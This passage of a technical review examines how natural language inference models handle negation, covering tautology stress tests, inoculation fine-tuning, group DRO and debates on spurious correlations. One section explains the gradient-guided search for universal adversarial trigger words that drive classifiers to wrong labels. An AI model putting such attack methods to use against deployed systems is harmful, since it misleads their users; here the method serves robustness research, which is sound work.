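Naik and colleagues also appended "and true is true" to the same hypotheses. They meant this version, which has no negation, as a test of word overlap, but it also works as a control. The accuracy a model loses on it is the effect of adding an irrelevant clause, and any further loss on "false is not true" roughly estimates the effect of "not". The table gives accuracy in percent on the matched set, and the last column is the difference between the two altered versions.

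| Model | Original pairs | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Extra loss with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's stacked network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 7.7 |
| Ensemble with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 5.9 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 3.2 |
| Simple recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 5.6 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 9.9 |

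On average, the models lost 23.3 points on the negated tautology and 17.2 points on "true is true" alone. Adding "not" accounts for the remaining 6 points or so, roughly a quarter of the loss. That share is about 14% for InferSent but half for the bag-of-words model, which adds up word representations without regard to order and so cannot link the "not" to the last clause.

The control is imperfect because the two tautologies differ by more than a "not". One also contains "false" and is a word longer, so "false" may account for some of the 6-point difference.

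The subtraction could also underestimate the effect of "not", because accuracy only records whether each answer is right. Suppose "true is true" changes the prediction for an entailed pair to neutral, and "false is not true" changes it to contradiction. The "not" has had an effect, but both predictions are wrong, so accuracy stays the same. If "true is true" had changed a correct prediction of contradiction to neutral, adding "not" might make it correct again. False contradictions didn't rise, which suggests that these shifts were uncommon, but we would need to compare each pair's labels under both tautologies to be sure.

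A sentence that ends in "and false is not true" is strange and might reasonably confuse people, but Naik and colleagues also don't report how often human annotators agreed with the intended label for the negated tautology. They had three annotators label samples of the altered pairs and found 91% agreement with the intended label for "true is true", and 85% for another test that adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.

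### Pretrained models lose more

The six models predate BERT. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same tests on the large versions of three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, after training them on MultiNLI. The models scored 86% to 90% on the original pairs and 57% to 60% on pairs with the negated tautology added. They lost 29 to 31 points, more than most of the older models did, although the newer models' scores were higher.

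Most of this loss, too, comes from the clause rather than the word "not". With "and true is true", BERT scored 61.2%, RoBERTa 64.3% and XLNet 71.0%, so the negation lowered their scores by 3.9, 5.3 and 11.0 points respectively. Moosavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller versions of the same models, averaging five training runs for each, and found drops of 4.0 points for BERT, 8.2 for RoBERTa and 5.1 for XLNet. BERT's figure is stable, but XLNet and RoBERTa swap places, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking.

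Again, the models mostly confused entailment with neutral rather than wrongly predicting contradiction. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT and XLNet mostly mislabeled entailments as neutral, while RoBERTa mostly mislabeled neutral pairs as entailed. Lower word overlap can't explain RoBERTa's errors, since it should make entailment predictions less likely.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the overlap explanation. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times and measured XLNet's accuracy each time. One copy lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it again, and with five it was nearly back to its original level. If the models were simply counting unfamiliar words, five copies should have lowered accuracy more than one did. Adding the clause to the premise had almost no effect, however many times they repeated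 it.

Attempts to reduce reliance on cues in the hypothesis also suggest that the test has little to do with them. Moosavi and colleagues tested two training methods that use a weak hypothesis-only model to find the pairs a cue can solve, then make the main model learn less from those pairs. The methods raised BERT's accuracy on the Hard MultiNLI pairs from 75.3% to 77.2% and 77.8%. On the negated tautology, BERT scored 55.5% without the methods, and 55.1% and 55.2% with them. If a learned link between "not" and contradiction caused the loss on the stress test, weakening such links should have recovered at least some of it. The methods may have weakened this particular link very little, but the lack of improvement fits the error counts.

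Chat models do better, though the published scores don't isolate negation. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro eight solved SNLI examples and then a sample of stress-test pairs. GPT-4o got 78% of the stress-test pairs right, compared with 91% on SNLI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 84%, compared with 90%. Both models are now old, and the study reports only one stress-test score for each.

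### Training on the test

A model may fail a test like this one because its training data contain no sentences ending in tautologies, or because the model is unable to learn what the test requires. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. They take a model trained on the original dataset and train it further on a small number of examples from the challenge set (the test built to isolate one phenomenon). Then they measure its accuracy on new examples from both the original dataset and the challenge set.

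If the model now does well on both datasets, they blame a lack of variety in the original data. If the extra examples don't help, they blame the model. If the model gets worse on the original data, the cause is less clear, and the two datasets may contain conflicting patterns.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to ESIM and DAM models trained on MultiNLI. With 100 examples of the negated tautology, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered pairs and kept its accuracy on the original ones. The results for "true is true" were the same. They concluded that the models probably fail both tests because of an easily fixed omission in the training data, not because they can't handle the meaning of the sentences.

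They chose each model's learning rate by its score on the challenge set, so the results look slightly better than they should. Even allowing for that, a 90% reduction in the gap is large. The more serious problem is that all 100 training examples and all the test examples end with the same five words, so a model can pass by learning to ignore them.

Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to a copy of every MultiNLI training pair and retrained two of their models on the originals and copies together. They then tested the models on that tautology and on a new one, "green is not red".

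The simple recurrent network learned the tautology it was trained on. Its accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, recovering 93% of the gap, much like ESIM, and it still got 70.2% of the original pairs right. But on "green is not red" it scored 49.0%, about the same as on "false is not true" before it was trained on any tautologies. Nie and Bansal's model did not learn even the trained tautology. It scored 49.3% on that one and 49.9% on the new one, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

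The two studies agree that a model can quickly learn to cope with one fixed tautology, so the early failure on that tautology was a gap in the data. They differ on what the repair shows. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the models could handle the phenomenon all along. The 49.0% result suggests that the simple network learned something much narrower, probably to ignore these five words, rather than the principle that a clause which is always true adds no information.

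Liu and colleagues' results on another stress test support the narrow reading. ESIM also closed the whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning after 100 examples, though this time its accuracy on the original data fell somewhat. They didn't believe it had learned arithmetic. They found that three rules about where "more than" and "less than" occur are enough to label 82% of that dataset correctly.

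I don't think the failure on "green is not red" proves a limit of the model. The retrained network saw hundreds of thousands of tautologies, but they were all the same one, and nothing in the data rewarded a more general rule. Training on many different tautologies and testing on unseen ones could separate a limit of the model from a gap in the training data. If the model still failed, that would point more towards a limit of the model. Neither group ran this experiment, and they also used different networks and very different amounts of extra training. The same method is more informative on pairs where the negation affects the label, as in the later MoNLI experiments on entailment reversal.

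### A single word in front

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for the shortest addition that would make a model fail on nearly every input. For SNLI, they added one word to the start of the hypothesis.

They didn't choose the word by hand. Their search starts with "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of pairs with the same label, say entailment, and aims for a wrong label, say contradiction. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The loss *L* is a number that gets smaller as the predictions get closer to the wrong label, and its gradient ∇*L* measures how it would change if the embedding of the current word changed slightly. Swapping the current word, with embedding *e*, for a new word with embedding *e′* therefore changes the loss by about

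(*e′* − *e*) · ∇*L*

The program computes this for every word in the vocabulary, tries the 40 most promising words, keeps the best one and repeats. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of ESIM and DAM, ran the search on development data and measured the effect on the test set.

The table shows what five of the resulting words did to entailed pairs, in percent.

| Word added in front | ESIM accuracy | DAM accuracy | DAM's most common answer |
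|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 89.49 | 89.46 | entailment (89.46) |
| nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | contradiction (99.43) |
| never | 0.50 | 1.07 | contradiction (95.90) |
| sad | 1.51 | 0.50 | neutral (94.19) |
| scared | 1.13 | 0.74 | neutral (94.30) |
| championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | neutral (98.40) |

The word "nobody" reduces ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs nearly to zero and shifts almost all of DAM's predictions to contradiction. The trigger words were also effective against a third model that was not used to find them, a version of DAM with richer word representations. Unlike the tautology, these words shift predictions toward the label the cue predicts, and "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the SNLI hypotheses. Wallace and colleagues concluded that SNLI models are highly sensitive to artifacts in their training data.

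That conclusion is about artifacts in general, and the results in the table aren't specific to negation. "Sad" and "championship" lower accuracy about as much as "never" does, but they push predictions toward neutral. Words other than negations can also push predictions toward contradiction. When Wallace and colleagues tested some of the words most associated with contradiction in the training data, DAM's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv".

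The word "not", by contrast, was among the words the search found for pushing predictions towards *entailment*, and it is more strongly associated with entailment in SNLI than about 95% of words. So the models had learned to link the individual words "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction, rather than learning that negation in general means contradiction. MultiNLI may differ from SNLI in this respect, but this result makes it less surprising that adding "false is not true" didn't greatly increase contradiction predictions.

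### Mars, zebras and spaghetti

Two later studies found more words of this kind. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to search for trigger words without any of the training data. ESIM got about 91% of entailed SNLI pairs right with no added word, 0.06% with "nobody" in front, 0.1% with "mars", 0.5% with "zebras" and 0.69% with "cats". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reran the original search and some simpler ones on SNLI. "Nobody" lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from 91% to 0.06%, "mars" to 0.12%, "zombie" to 0.18% and "sisters" to 0.6%.

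The 2026 results don't establish that any random word in front of the hypothesis breaks these models. Arockiaraj and colleagues call "sisters" and "zombie" random triggers because their program drew candidates at random from the vocabulary, but it then kept the candidates that did the most damage. The closest they came to an ordinary word was "spaghetti", which they picked by hand. It left accuracy on entailed pairs at 20%, which is still a collapse but a much smaller one than "sisters" and "zombie" caused.

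Many of the strange trigger words are themselves cues for contradiction. When SNLI workers needed a false caption, they used words such as "cats", "aliens" and "zombies" as well as "nobody". Wallace and colleagues report that "cats" and "aliens" both rank in the top 1% of words for association with contradiction. The trigger experiments therefore support the view that the models rely on individual words, only some of which are negation words.

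The models may also have a weakness unrelated to cues. Single trigger words did little harm to contradictions, lowering accuracy by only 8 points on average for ESIM and by 18 and 19 for the other two models. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models need the premise and hypothesis to share words before they predict entailment, and one fixed word cannot supply that overlap. If so, adding a word that is absent from the premise should make the models less likely to predict entailment, whatever the word means. This would make entailed pairs easy to break, and it is much the same explanation as the one for the tautologies.

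### Does the added word keep the label?

Adding "false is not true" to a sentence leaves the label unchanged because a tautology doesn't alter what the sentence says. That argument doesn't apply to "nobody", since "Nobody there are animals outdoors" isn't a grammatical sentence. A reader who tried to make sense of it would most likely take it as denying that there are animals outdoors, which would make contradiction the correct label.

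Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, raised this objection and measured how much it matters in fact checking, a task closely related to NLI in which a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They ran the same kind of search against a RoBERTa model. Of the 18 most effective words, 8 were negations such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". The ten words that best turned "supports" into "refutes" lowered the model's F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060.

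They then also required the search to keep the claim similar in meaning, as judged by a second model. Only 1 of the 18 best trigger words was now a negation, and the F1 score for the same kind of claim fell only to 0.702. Much of the original drop in F1 may therefore have come from words that actually reversed the claim. The measurement isn't clean, since the similarity model could also mishandle negation, but the difference is large.

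The objection is strong for entailed pairs, because negating an entailed hypothesis produces a contradiction. It is much weaker for neutral pairs, because a premise that neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis also neither entails nor contradicts its negation. So even if "nobody" is read as negating everything after it, a neutral pair should stay neutral.

Adding "nobody" at the front raised the share of neutral pairs that DAM labeled as contradictions from 8.6% to 91.5%, and ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 84.6% to 0.5%. I think these figures are better evidence of cue errors than the better-known 99.43%. The added word's unfamiliarity can't explain the errors, since unfamiliar material should make a pair look more neutral. However, adding "sleeping" has nearly the same effect, with 84% of neutral pairs labeled as contradictions, so here too the models are reacting to particular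 words and not to negation as such.

### Negating a sentence about something else

A newer version of the design avoids most of these difficulties by putting the irrelevant negation in a separate, ordinary sentence. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave language models three short statements about who did what, followed by a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Only one of the statements describes the same event as the claim. If the claim is that John visited a certain place, the statement "John did not visit" that place makes it false, and whether somebody else did something else is irrelevant.

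Doan and colleagues then added or removed "did not" in one of the three statements. When they changed an irrelevant statement, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 92.1%. Changing the relevant statement shifted the models' preference between "true" and "false" more than changing an irrelevant one did, by a factor of 37 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in Phi-4 Mini.

The tautology and trigger experiments lack the second measurement. A model that ignored every "not" would also give stable answers after an irrelevant change, but the comparison rules this out because the same edit has a large effect where it should. The correct label is also clear, and there is no strange clause that could itself cause errors.

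The sentences all follow one simple pattern, though, with proper names and a plain "did not". The two models are also not a random sample, because Doan and colleagues tested seven models of similar size and analyzed two of the three that passed all their behavioral tests. The other four scored below 60% when the claim and the statement described different events, where the right answer is that the claim's truth cannot be determined.

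## Rebalancing MultiNLI so that negation no longer predicts contradiction

The tautology and trigger experiments change the sentences and check whether the prediction changes. Researchers can also test models on unmodified pairs for which the negation cue gives the wrong answer. MultiNLI contains a few thousand entailed and neutral hypotheses with words like "no" and "never", and a model that relies on the cue should do badly on them. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues made this a standard test of robustness and proposed a training method to raise the score.

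### Six groups, scored by the worst

They sorted the pairs into the six groups from the earlier table, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A cue model that reacts only to these four words would get 98.3% of the training pairs right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

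Sagawa and colleagues couldn't use the official MultiNLI test set, because only online leaderboards can score it and they don't break accuracy down by group. They made their own split from the public data and kept 30% of it for testing, instead of the usual 5%, so that even the rare groups would have enough test pairs.

The four-word list omits "not", the most common English negation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much this leaves out. It examined a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI pairs using a list of 21 words that includes "not" and contractions such as "didn't". About 32% of the contradictions had one of these words in the hypothesis, and 53% of the hypotheses with such a word were contradictions. For the four-word list, the corresponding figures are 16% and 76%.

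By subtraction, hypotheses whose only negation is "not" or a contraction make up about 13% of the data, and about 40% of them are contradictions, compared with 33% of all pairs. The sample is small and the two lists don't match exactly, but "not" seems to be a much weaker cue in MultiNLI than "no" or "never". This may partly explain why adding "false is not true" produced so few false contradictions. The groups "without negation" include the hypotheses negated only by "not" or a contraction, so they contain more negated hypotheses than the groups "with negation" do.

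### Training for the average and for the worst group

Ordinary training, which the machine-learning literature calls *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss on group *g*, *n*<sub>g</sub> is the size of that group and *N* is the size of the training set, ordinary training solves

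minimize over θ: Σ<sub>g</sub> (*n*<sub>g</sub> / *N*) · *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

Entailed hypotheses with a listed negation word make up 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, or 0.7%. Getting all of them wrong adds little to a model's average loss, and the model can offset that increase if associating these words with contradiction makes it more confident on the 11,158 contradictions that contain one.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) drops the group sizes and minimizes the largest of the six losses:

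minimize over θ: max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

Computing all six losses on the full training set before every update would be far too slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, with equal chances, and draw a training pair from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that pair and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant.
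3. Rescale the six weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model's parameters as in ordinary training, but scale the size of the update by the group's weight.

A group with a high loss gains weight each time the program draws from it. Suppose η is 0.01, the loss is 1.5 on entailed hypotheses with a negation word and 0.3 on the other five groups, and all the weights start at 1/6. After 100 draws from each group, the weight of the high-loss group has grown by a factor of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 and the others by exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35. Rescaling gives the high-loss group 40% of the total weight, up from 17%. In real training, its loss would fall as the model learned from it, and the weight would then move to whichever group had the highest loss.

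Group DRO gave almost no benefit at first. After Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT for 20 passes over the data, worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training. Both models had nearly memorized the training pairs and classified at least 99% of every group correctly. When the loss is close to zero on every group, so are its average and maximum, and the two training objectives barely differ.

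They then stopped training after three passes, before the models could memorize the training data. Group DRO now reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, and its average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 81.4% versus 82.8%. Stronger penalties on large parameter values helped a great deal on their two image datasets but did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

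### Simpler methods and newer ones

*Subsampling* discards pairs until all six groups are the size of the smallest. On this split that leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 pairs, 4.4% of the training data. Drawing from the small groups more often keeps all the data but repeats the rare pairs many times. When Sagawa and colleagues drew from each group with equal probability, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. They suggest that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

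*Product of experts* adds a second, limited model that receives only the suspected cues. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities and applies the loss to the product, and at test time researchers use the main model alone. Suppose the limited model receives only whether a listed negation word is present. From the group counts, it would learn to give a hypothesis with such a word a 76% chance of contradiction and a 10% chance of entailment. If the main model still gives all three labels equal probability, the product matches the limited model's probabilities. The size of the gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is then 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 for a contradiction and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for an entailed pair. Without the limited model, both would be 0.67. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the cue gives the wrong answer.

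*Last-layer retraining* takes a normally trained model, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on balanced data. The last layer turns the model's internal representation into a label, and the method assumes that this representation already contains the necessary information but the last layer weights it badly.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, introduced SCER, which works directly on the model's internal representations. It computes the average representation of each group. The difference between the averages of two groups with the same label, one with negation words and one without, gives a "spurious" direction. The difference between the averages of two groups with different labels, both with negation words or both without, gives a "core" direction. SCER trains on the worst group's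 loss, adding a penalty if the final layer relies on the spurious direction and a reward if it relies on the core direction.

### Scores since 2019

The table gives worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI in percent. The 2019 column comes from Sagawa and colleagues, the 2025 column from Park and colleagues, and the 2026 columns from Ravuru and Srivastava. Park and colleagues took many of their baseline figures from an earlier benchmark study.

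| Training method | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2025 | BERT, 2026 | RoBERTa, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 | 66.8 | 62.07 | 71.26 |
| Drawing more often from rare groups | 64.8 | 72.3 | – | – |
| Group DRO | 77.7 | 76.0 | – | – |
| Product of experts | – | – | 71.26 | 77.01 |
| Last-layer retraining | – | 68.5 | 37.93 | 70.88 |
| SCER | – | 76.8 | 73.93 | 77.01 |

Park and colleagues compared 20 methods, and theirs, SCER, scored highest, 0.8 points ahead of group DRO. Both scores varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between training runs and were below the 77.7% that group DRO reached in 2019. In a second comparison with a different set-up, SCER scored 77.9% and a version of group DRO scored 73.5%. Researchers have thus made little clear progress with BERT on this test since the first paper. Park and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every model,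 including those trained without the groups, so all 20 methods used the group labels to some extent.

The 2026 scores come from a much smaller test. Ravuru and Srivastava used the standard matched development set of MultiNLI, where the hardest group for their models, neutral hypotheses with a listed negation word, has only 87 pairs. Each pair accounts for 1.15 percentage points, so BERT's improvement from 62.07% to 73.93% amounts to about ten more correct answers. Three methods tied at 77.01% with RoBERTa because each got 67 of the 87 pairs right on average. If a model's true accuracy on such pairs is 70%, its score on a random set of 87 has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Ravuru and Srivastava averaged over three training runs, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty because all three runs use the same pairs.

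In the 2019 test, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with an uncertainty of 1.6 points, which implies that the group had about 900 pairs. That is the expected number of entailed hypotheses with a negation word, so the two studies probably measured accuracy on different labels.

Last-layer retraining improved BERT slightly in the 2025 comparison but lowered its score by 24 points in the 2026 one, a difference that noise can't explain. The 2025 comparison trained the final layer on held-out pairs balanced by group, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava balanced training pairs on nine surface patterns at once, including word overlap and hypothesis length. They think a new final layer is too simple to correct for patterns spread across three labels. When they tried the method's original recipe, BERT's overall accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 52% to 80% across three runs. With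 RoBERTa the method was stable but did not help.

### When is a correlation spurious?

All these methods treat the link between negation words and contradiction as something to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued for this most broadly in *Competency Problems*, claiming that in a language understanding task "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious", where a feature is, roughly, a single word. In their ideal dataset, no word on its own provides any information about the label.

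Context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" suggests a good review until "not" or "anything but" comes before it. Writers use such reversals more often in some kinds of text than in others, so a model that relies on negation being rare has not learned to understand text, even if it does well on data where negation is rare.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a miniature language of reviews. Every sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a plain or negated verb phrase ("was", "wasn't") and an adjective phrase ("delicious", "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb and adjective phrases. A positive review combines a plain verb with a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with a negative adjective. A negative review combines a plain verb with a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a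 negated verb with a positive adjective.

Negation provides no information about sentiment if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, which means β₊ = β₋. The adjective provides no information if positive adjectives are equally common in both, which means β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only if β₊ = β₋ = ½, so that half of all sentences are negated. If writers instead negate 20% of sentences in both kinds of review, negation still provides no information, but 80% of positive reviews contain a positive adjective, compared with 20% of negative ones. By Gardner and colleagues' standard that correlation is spurious, although nobody would call it a bias in the data. A richer language adds more conditions, so practically every real dataset has many spurious correlations by this standard.

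Eisenstein prefers to ask whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, so this kind of correlation is worth removing. By contrast, removing "wasn't" from a sentence reverses the sentiment even in the perfectly balanced language, where the word has no correlation with sentiment.

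Neither standard gives a reason to single out negation words, since in the miniature language both the adjective and the negation can correlate with the label and change it. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task. For MultiNLI, we know that hurried workers wrote "no" and "never" into their false sentences, and there is little reason to expect the same habit in other text. But this habit explains only part of the correlation, because denying something is also a normal way of contradicting it. The share of contradictions among hypotheses with "no" would probably exceed one third even in unbiased data, so equal shares are a convenient training target rather than a property of English.

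### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this distinction as two probabilities borrowed from research on causation. Both relate a feature, such as the word "not", to a label, such as contradiction.

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
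- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

In symbols, let *Y* be the label, *X* the feature and *C* the rest of the text, and write *Y*(*X* = *x*) for the label the example would have if somebody set the feature to *x*:

PN = P( *Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *C* = *c*, *Y* = *y* )

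PS = P( *Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *C* = *c*, *Y* ≠ *y* )

Averaging a feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) over contexts gives one value of each. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so any feature that doesn't always produce the label is spurious to some degree. A film director's name in a review has a PN and PS near zero, and a good model should ignore it. Joshi and colleagues put negation words in a different class, with a high PN and a low PS. A good model has to use these features but can't rely on them alone.

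In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Removing "not" would end the contradiction, so the word is necessary there. It is not necessary when the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", because her anger already contradicts the premise.

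To estimate the PN of negation, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the negation word with another word that fits the sentence, then labeled the new pairs themselves. The label changed in 80% of cases, but they used only 20 examples, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 90%.

They give no estimate of the PS, but the logic of negation suggests one. Negating a whole hypothesis turns an entailed pair into a contradiction but leaves a neutral pair neutral. Among the MultiNLI hypotheses that have no listed negation word and are not contradictions, 67,376 are entailed and 66,630 are neutral, so the PS of "not" for contradiction should be about one half. That is well short of sufficient but hardly "low", and it partly explains why models adopt the shortcut so readily. A model that predicts contradiction whenever it finds a negation will be right if the original hypothesis was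 entailed and wrong if it was neutral.

### Balancing and erasing

Joshi and colleagues expected methods for removing a correlation to work differently on irrelevant features than on necessary ones. For the irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, so that a quarter of the pairs had it and 90% of those were neutral. For the necessary feature, they used word overlap between the sentences in their main experiments. They tested negation only in supplementary experiments.

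Joshi and colleagues did not include a negation condition in their balancing experiment. They made the three labels equally common among pairs with "!!" and among pairs without it, trained RoBERTa-large on one set and tested it on both. Accuracy was about the same on each, as expected if the model ignores the punctuation. They then did the same with pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise and pairs in which fewer than 20% do. A model trained on the high-overlap pairs did poorly on the low-overlap ones, especially when the label was entailment, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

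They explain that the two sets demand different skills. Entailment with high overlap often depends on synonyms, while entailment with low overlap can depend on world knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold. Hypotheses with and without negation words such as "never" should also demand different skills, but this is an argument by analogy.

A second set of tests did include negation. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large in several ways, then trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to detect from the model's internal representation whether a pair had the feature. They report the probe's accuracy and a compression score, which is higher when the probe can extract the feature more easily.

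| Training method | "!!": accuracy (%) | "!!": compression | Negation: accuracy (%) | Negation: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Subsampling | 97.7 | 10.2 | 87.8 | 2.6 |
| Product of experts | 99.9 | 42.9 | 88.9 | 2.8 |
| Group DRO | 100 | 14.7 | 89.8 | 2.8 |

Subsampling and group DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, while negation stayed as easy to extract as before or became slightly easier. Joshi and colleagues consider this expected, since a model must represent "not" to interpret "not good" correctly. They found the same pattern in a small artificial task where the label depends on whether two symbols match, and a third symbol reverses the label. The reversing symbol remained easy to extract even when it was uncorrelated with the label. Detecting negation with a probe in a rebalanced model is therefore not evidence that the rebalancing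 failed.

Some researchers try to remove the feature from the representation. One method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier can detect it. When Joshi and colleagues removed "!!", accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. When they removed word overlap, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply after about 300 rounds. When they removed negation, accuracy fell much less than with overlap for most of the process, then collapsed suddenly.

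The collapse fits their view that a model can't do the task without negation, but the representation has only 1,024 dimensions, and deleting hundreds of them could damage almost anything the model does. The "!!" condition is only a partial control, because punctuation the model can recognize almost perfectly may take up few directions.

Ravuru and Srivastava got mixed results from a gentler method that erases the chosen features in a single step. They removed all the surface patterns each model relied on, not just negation. BERT lost about 15 points of overall accuracy on MultiNLI, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 35%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy stayed at 71%, the same as after ordinary training. So the damage from erasure depends on the model as well as on whether the feature is necessary.

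### What a higher score says about composition

BERT's 66% accuracy on its worst group after ordinary training already rules out the pure cue model, which would score zero. The rise to 77.7% under group DRO is also evidence against reliance on the cue. The training data is the same and the test pairs are unaltered MultiNLI sentences, so the model must have become less inclined to answer "contradiction" when a listed word is present and the label is something else.

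But a model can do that without getting any better at reading negation. In the ordinary training data, a hypothesis with a listed word is 7.3 times as likely to be a contradiction as an entailment. Balancing the groups makes the two equally likely. A model that adjusted only for this change would divide its odds of contradiction over entailment by 7.3 whenever a listed word appeared. A pair it had predicted to be 80% contradiction and 20% entailment would switch to entailment. Accuracy would rise on the rare groups and fall on negated contradictions. The 1.4-point loss in average accuracy under group DRO could come from this shift, though it could also have other causes.

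Joshi and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation, that the rare groups contain unusual constructions, such as double negation, and balancing the data gives the model more training on them. If so, the gain reflects some progress in composition, at least for the kinds of sentences found among the 3,513 entailed and neutral training hypotheses with a listed word. Comparing accuracy on all six groups before and after balancing would help distinguish the two explanations. If balancing only changed the odds, accuracy should fall on negated contradictions about as much as it rises elsewhere, once the group sizes are equal.

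The score is also a poor measure of whether a model ignores negation. Neutral hypotheses that contain a negation usually stay neutral without it, so a model that ignored every "no" could get most of the 87 pairs in the 2026 test right. Entailed hypotheses are more demanding, but a wrong answer on them doesn't reveal its cause. As with the "not awake" pair, a model will usually answer "contradiction" whether it ignores the negation or treats it as a sign of contradiction.

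Balancing the six groups leaves cues that involve both sentences largely in place. Ravuru and Srivastava identified one such cue, in which exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". In their sample, 73% of the pairs that fit this pattern were contradictions. They had GPT-4o rewrite such pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label, and a second language model checked the results. Both BERT and RoBERTa became less confident in "contradiction" after the rewriting. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of this one may be smaller than it looks. Still, the test measures reliance on the cue more directly than a worst-group score does, because it compares a model's answers to two versions of the same pair.

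A model could do well on the rare groups by refining this cue, predicting contradiction if one sentence is negated and entailment if both are. It would get many pairs such as "Nobody came" and "No one showed up" right, but would get "The man is asleep" and "The man is not awake" wrong. MultiNLI's test pairs can't rule this out, because the writers seldom wrote pairs for which counting negations gives the wrong answer.

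## Benchmarks rewritten so that negation decides the label

MultiNLI has few pairs that a rule based on counting negations gets wrong. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) made harder pairs by adding "not" to sentences from SNLI, MultiNLI and Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE). RTE is an older collection of 5,767 pairs with only two labels, entailment and no entailment.

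### Negations that make no difference

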